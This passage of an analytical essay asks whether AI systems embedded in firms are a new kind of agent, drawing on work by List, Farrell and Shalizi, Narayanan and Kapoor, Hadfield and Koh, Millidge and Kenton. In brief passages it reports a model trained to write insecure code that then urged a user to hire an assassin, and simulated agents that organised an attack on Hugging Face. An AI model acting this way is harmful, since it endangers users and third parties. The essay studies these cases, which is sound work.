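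List thinks an AI system poses a qualitatively new risk if it makes high-stakes decisions or moves freely through an uncontrolled environment, unlike a robotic floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel. His reason is that artefacts would then be genuine decision-makers, "perhaps for the first time in human history". If companies are artificial agents too, this claim can be true only if it matters that companies are made of people.

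Some philosophers doubt that group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account of group agents with one in which individuals synchronise their intentions. If a company is only individuals doing this, it is not a precedent for embedded AI systems, and those systems look newer.

### When the reasoning leaves human heads

In January 1956, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted to try out the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, but their computer hadn't arrived. According to Simon's account, quoted in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (Shalizi, 2025), they wrote the program's rules and data on index cards and gave one to each member of a group made up of Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. The group proved the theorems by following the cards.

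In a company, it can make a difference whether people or computers hold the cards, because employees understand much of what they are doing and can object, tell outsiders or leave. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example. If the US Air Force proposes an expensive vanity project, Navy officers have the expertise to recognise it and a motive to tell their friends in Congress. The essay also quotes Dean Ball, who later drafted the Trump administration's AI plan, predicting that a manager would be able to say "jump" and millions of agents would answer "how high?"

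Suppose a fraud needs the cooperation of 50 employees, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰

or about 64%. If three people can carry out the same fraud with the help of AI, the chance that one of the three reports it is about 6%.

Like employees, AI systems can refuse instructions, and developers train them to do so. But 50 copies of a model don't decide independently. If every copy with the same instructions made the same decision, and the model had a 2% chance of reporting a fraud, the chance that at least one of the 50 copies reported it would also be 2%. A developer might make the model far more likely to refuse than any employee, but then one developer would be deciding what AI workers in thousands of organisations refuse to do.

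Human involvement doesn't always improve an organisation. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated the harvest, the central government took grain based on their figures, and more than 30 million people starved. An independent count might have exposed the shortage. However, Farrell and Shalizi expect that officials whose careers depended on an AI system's reports would try to manipulate the documents it reads.

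So the difference the reply points to is real, but the reply doesn't show that it is always for the worse. Every earlier corporation needed many people to go along with what it did. A company whose judgment comes from models needs fewer, though the number depends on how much of the work its staff still handle. At Andon Market, for example, a clerk could ignore the AI manager's request to leave the sales floor.

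### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They call it a normal technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the term doesn't mean minor.

*AI as Normal Technology* relies on the difference between inventing something and using it widely. In slides of the same title, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products built on it, such as a code editor. People then adopt the products and eventually adapt their habits and organisations to them. He stresses the "big gap between models and products". We can't tell from a test of a model whether a product is useful.

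Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and existing institutions to be enough to keep humans in control, according to an Aalborg University guide for students. Stephens reproduces their essay's outline in a post of the same title. The outline recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and rejects the usual concept of "superintelligence" as incoherent.

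The AI-run shops are a strong example of the gap between models and products. Models that could write good software still sold goods below cost and failed to schedule staff. The software company that doubled its output of code changes within ten months is a weaker example, though its circumstances were unusually favourable.

The comparison with electricity is also imperfect because an electric motor couldn't help its owner redesign the factory, while a model can read a firm's documents and write the software that connects it to the firm's accounts. If AI can do much of the work of its own adoption, the slowest stage could become much shorter. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the delays come mostly from people, who have to agree on new responsibilities and learn to trust the results, and that better software doesn't settle disputes between departments.

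The post *AI is not normal technology*, written about a year after the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but people's reasons for liking the essay aren't evidence about how fast AI will spread.

All of this is compatible with calling an embedded system an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast how quickly AI will change society and whether people will stay in control. Someone could accept their forecast and still think the workshop's invoice system is the first of its kind.

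### AI as social technology

Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies rather than with electricity. With Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are a new way for people to use information other people have accumulated. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, the model lets them draw on the thousands of letters other people wrote that are in its training data. Shalizi compares this to using a library's card catalogue, and thinks worrying that models will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as worrying that a catalogue will.

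In this view, markets, bureaucracies and models make a complicated world manageable by discarding most of the detail. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The owners of grain elevators could then profit at the farmers' expense by mixing good grain with bad until the result just qualified for the higher grade. The farmers had trouble explaining what was wrong with such a technical-looking system.

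An embedded system's memory could cause similar trouble. If it reduces two years of emails to "Harlow Timber: often late", Harlow may lose orders because the summary leaves out a flood and a rail strike. Harlow's owner would have even more difficulty than the farmers finding out why.

Shalizi doesn't think language models are agents. In his view, they don't have goals even in the way a thermostat does, and telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of one.

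This is more convincing for a model on its own than for one embedded in a larger system. A thermostat seems to have a goal because the room's temperature affects what it does next. A single call to a model has no such feedback loop, but a scaffold adds one by returning the result of each action to the model's context. When the invoice system finds no email from Harlow and tries a different search, it is correcting itself at least as much as a thermostat does. The model may be producing the text that would follow a description of a good bookkeeper, but the scaffold acts on that text and pays Harlow.

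Farrell and Shalizi also make the testable claim that statistical models do well on average by doing worse in rare situations, and may give no sign that a situation is rare. A human official can use a strange case to refine their understanding of a rule, while a program tends to apply the pattern it already has. In a small example, Luna repeatedly asked for an electrical cover to be picked up, mistaking it for a coaster. But people also do badly in unfamiliar situations, and models keep improving at tasks they once failed. The claim would be more useful with an estimate of how much worse models do than people in rare situations and how quickly that gap shrinks.

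Their argument about trade-offs is stronger. During the Depression, US officials had to choose between job schemes that would stimulate the economy and those that would help the unemployed immediately. More intelligence doesn't reveal a correct way to weigh these goals against each other, so somebody has to make a political choice. An AI system with delegated authority could make that choice, but people who disagreed with its priorities would have no reason to accept the result as neutral.

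List compares AI to organisations because he thinks companies and AI systems can both be intentional agents. Farrell and Shalizi also make the comparison, but because they think markets, bureaucracies and current AI all lack anything we could reasonably call intentions.

### Why economists can't just relabel the humans

Hadfield and Koh argue against putting AI agents into the roles of buyers, workers and managers in economists' existing detailed models. Some of their evidence is old, such as a 2024 test of economic reasoning in which the best AI model did only 33% better than guessing. Their better arguments don't depend on a particular AI model.

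For example, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. The model then also suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. Programmers who start writing insecure code don't normally start recommending murder, so experience with human employees would have been a poor guide. Small differences can also add up when many agents interact, since each reacts to what the others are likely to do.

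AI agents could also make commitments that people can't. Suppose two traders earn €300 each if both keep a deal. If only one cheats, the cheat earns €500 and the other nothing, and if both cheat, they earn €100 each. In a single meeting, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose each trader sends a program that can read the other's code, and both send this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the deal. Otherwise, cheat.*

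Both traders now earn €300. A trader who sends any other program gets at most €100, so neither has a reason to change. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this kind of equilibrium in 2004. People can promise to cooperate but can't read each other's minds. Reaching this equilibrium is harder for language models than it sounds, because two copies with identical weights can act differently in different contexts, and each side needs proof of what the other is running.

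Hadfield and Koh also expect AI agents to change the size of firms. Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Part of the answer is that a large staff is difficult to coordinate, because people can pass on only so much of what they know and many would rather not work hard. Copies of a model can exchange information much faster than people can, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. If coordination becomes easy enough, Hadfield and Koh think many specialised firms could suddenly give way to a few that operate in almost every industry.

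The evidence so far is mixed on whether these systems are a new kind of agent or an old kind relabelled. The simulated agents that had to pay for their own energy made loans to one another, held elections and broke campaign promises, much as people do. But few groups of 1,200 human strangers would have organised an attack as quickly as OpenAI's agents did in July.

### One copy, three ways to organise it

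A human employee's identity, skills, memory and right to be paid all belong to one person. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) argue in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that designers can assign these separately for artificial agents. A program can copy an agent's skill without copying its bank account or the promises it has made.

Gurney and Morstatter tested this in a small simulation. Sixteen providers offered to plan routes for eight customers, who posted 64 jobs. A program made an exact copy of each provider's planning skill. The researchers then ran the same jobs under three sets of rules.

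| | What the copy is | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New supplier | An independent business | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Licence | Extra capacity for the original provider | A temporary worker program with no account | The original provider | 24, plus 64 temporary programs |
| Succession | An heir, which takes over the original's commitment but not its balance | The original and its heir together | Whichever does the job | 40 |

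The routes, results and completion times were identical under all three arrangements. Only the rights and duties differed, so an engineer watching the computers couldn't have told from these results who owed what to whom.

The simulation shows little more than that the three arrangements are coherent. Every job succeeded, so it did not test what happens when an original and its heir both fail to do what they jointly owe. Gurney and Morstatter also say that the simulation has no bearing on efficiency or incentives.

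Companies already separate many of these things. A firm can license a patent, hire temporary staff or split into two firms that divide its debts. Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that parts of their succession arrangement resemble existing law, though a limited search found no complete equivalent. AI systems differ more from employees, because nobody could previously copy a bookkeeper's general competence without the promises the bookkeeper had made.

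For now, this freedom is mostly theoretical. If the furniture workshop's owner copies her system for a second workshop, she still owes Harlow its money, whichever copy made the promise. Which copy made it would matter in practice if the copies belonged to separate companies, which the Delaware proposal would allow.

### Does agency move up to larger wholes?

The larger systems that AI agents form may be a better thing to look at than the individual embedded system. In a July 2026 blog post that he describes as speculative, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that self-sufficient agents will become rare, and that the larger systems agents form will be self-sufficient instead.

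He distinguishes between working out a new answer and reusing one that somebody has already found. He compares the problems a civilisation has solved to a sphere, with new work going on only at the surface. A sphere's surface divided by its volume is

3 / r

so doubling the radius halves the share of new work. Most minds would then spend their time finding and adapting old answers, and few would need every ability that a hunter-gatherer needed to survive. Millidge says himself that the sphere is only a metaphor.

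Millidge also argues from specialisation. A liver cell has lost the ability to live and reproduce on its own, but the body it belongs to can do both. He expects AI minds to specialise in a similar way once they can exchange information fast enough to merge parts of themselves. He assumes that many AI systems exist, that no single one dominates, and that each keeps some individuality.

Millidge also argues that cheaper communication makes it easier to buy from outsiders, which should make firms smaller, but also makes a large organisation easier to run. In practice, firms and states have grown. These opposing effects make the prediction of a few giant firms less certain than it may seem, although Millidge thinks many separate firms could end up much the same as a few giant ones. If thousands of firms coordinated almost perfectly, it might be more useful to treat them as one agent.

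Present systems fit this picture only partly. An embedded system isn't self-sufficient, since different companies may supply its model, its server and its bank account. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work and took on tasks that benefited the group. But the specialisation Millidge expects hasn't appeared inside the models. The same general-purpose model can run a shop, write code and review contracts, and its role depends mostly on its instructions, notes and tools.

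### Model, scaffold or firm: where the agent ends

If agency can belong to a larger whole, we need a way to tell where a particular agent ends. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way, provided it could find out about the change. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

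Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it wanted to go 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Now someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that learns about this will start going left, which shows that it was going right because of the cheese.

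A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts but the finished policy generally doesn't.

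In an AI-run shop whose owner can replace the model, the model's weights are frozen, so by analogy with the finished policy, the model alone isn't an agent. One could object that the model would respond, as a person would, if someone wrote in its context that candles no longer sell. Whether this counts depends on whether we treat the message as changing how the model decides or as just a different input, and the definition leaves some room for either reading.

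It is clearer that an AI system running a shop adapts when we count its scaffold and memory along with the model. If a supplier doubles the price of candles, the inventory system records the new cost, the record enters the model's context and the shop charges more. But the system may not adapt to every change. Claudius, for example, kept its price for a drink that was free in the next fridge.

Some changes call for a response that only the owner can make. If the model keeps getting the staff schedule wrong, the shop's system can't normally replace it with a better one, but the owner can. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claudius new procedures and a newer model. For changes like these, the smallest unit that passes the test includes the owner.

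The agent's boundary therefore depends on which change we ask about, and it can move over time. Suppose the owner checks the shop's accounts every week and would replace a model that lost money. The system and its owner together then adapt to falling profits. If the shop covers its own costs and she stops checking, the pair no longer adapts and only the system's own responses remain, even though the software and ownership are unchanged.

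Kenton and colleagues also have a test for whether an agent values something for its own sake. The test is to cut the link between that thing and its later effects, and see whether the agent still cares about it. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, the mouse would stop taking account of how slippery the ice was, so its position mattered only as a means to getting the cheese.

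This test might find two agents with different goals at Andon Market. Luna's task was to make a profit. Andon Labs left the price tags off for the sake of the experiment, which reduced sales. If a change made the shop less profitable but more informative, Luna should try to reverse it, while Andon Labs might welcome it. Nobody has run this test, and Luna's candle purchases suggest it didn't respond very reliably to profit. Still, calling the whole shop one agent would hide a conflict that helps explain what happened there.

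### Which disagreements are about facts

"Qualitatively new" can refer to a property that no earlier system had, a threshold past which things develop differently, or a need for new explanations or laws. The positions differ on each of these.

| Position | New property | Threshold | New explanation or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporations are already artificial agents | No: records, assets and powers are centuries old | Says little about this | Mostly an extension of ideas about corporations, with extra rules for high-stakes AI |
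| AI is a normal technology | No more than electricity had | No: change takes decades | Mostly no: strengthen existing institutions |
| AI is a social technology | Yes, as a way of condensing human culture, but not as an agent | No sudden break | Social science and computer science together |
| AI agents aren't relabelled humans | Yes, such as code that other agents can read | Possibly, if a few firms take over many industries | Yes: new economic models and rules on identity and liability |
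| Identity, memory and payment can come apart | Yes: general skill without the person | Says little about this | Possibly institutions with no human equivalent |
| Agency moves up to larger wholes | Not in today's separate systems | Yes, once minds can share information fast enough | Yes: treat the whole as the agent |

Much of the dispute over whether companies and AI systems are agents is about what words mean. List and Shalizi could agree on every email Luna sent and still disagree about whether it had intentions, because List requires much less for an intention. But it is a factual question whether treating an organisation as one agent predicts its behaviour better than studying the factions inside it. It may well do so for a small shop but not for the Pentagon.

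The word "normal" causes similar trouble. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, predicts that the label will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Readers who take it to mean "unimportant" will object to a claim that Narayanan and Kapoor never made. But Narayanan and Kapoor do have a factual disagreement with people who expect rapid change, about what will happen in the next ten years.

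The disagreement about corporations' reliance on human minds is also factual. Both sides accept that corporations have long had money and power. They differ on how much employees' ability to refuse, leak or leave has restrained those corporations, and on whether AI systems or outside checks could replace that restraint. Two further factual questions are whether firms will grow or split up as coordination gets cheaper, and whether human officials will keep their advantage in unusual cases.

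A choice of words can still have practical effects once it enters the law. List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if engineers make it capable of moral agency or someone else takes on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that the moral requirement is too demanding and that regulators can check a system's quality in other ways. Under List's rule, before switching on a scheduling system, a hospital might have to prove that the system can reason morally or find someone to accept liability for it. Under the alternative, the hospital might only have to show that the system schedules operations safely.
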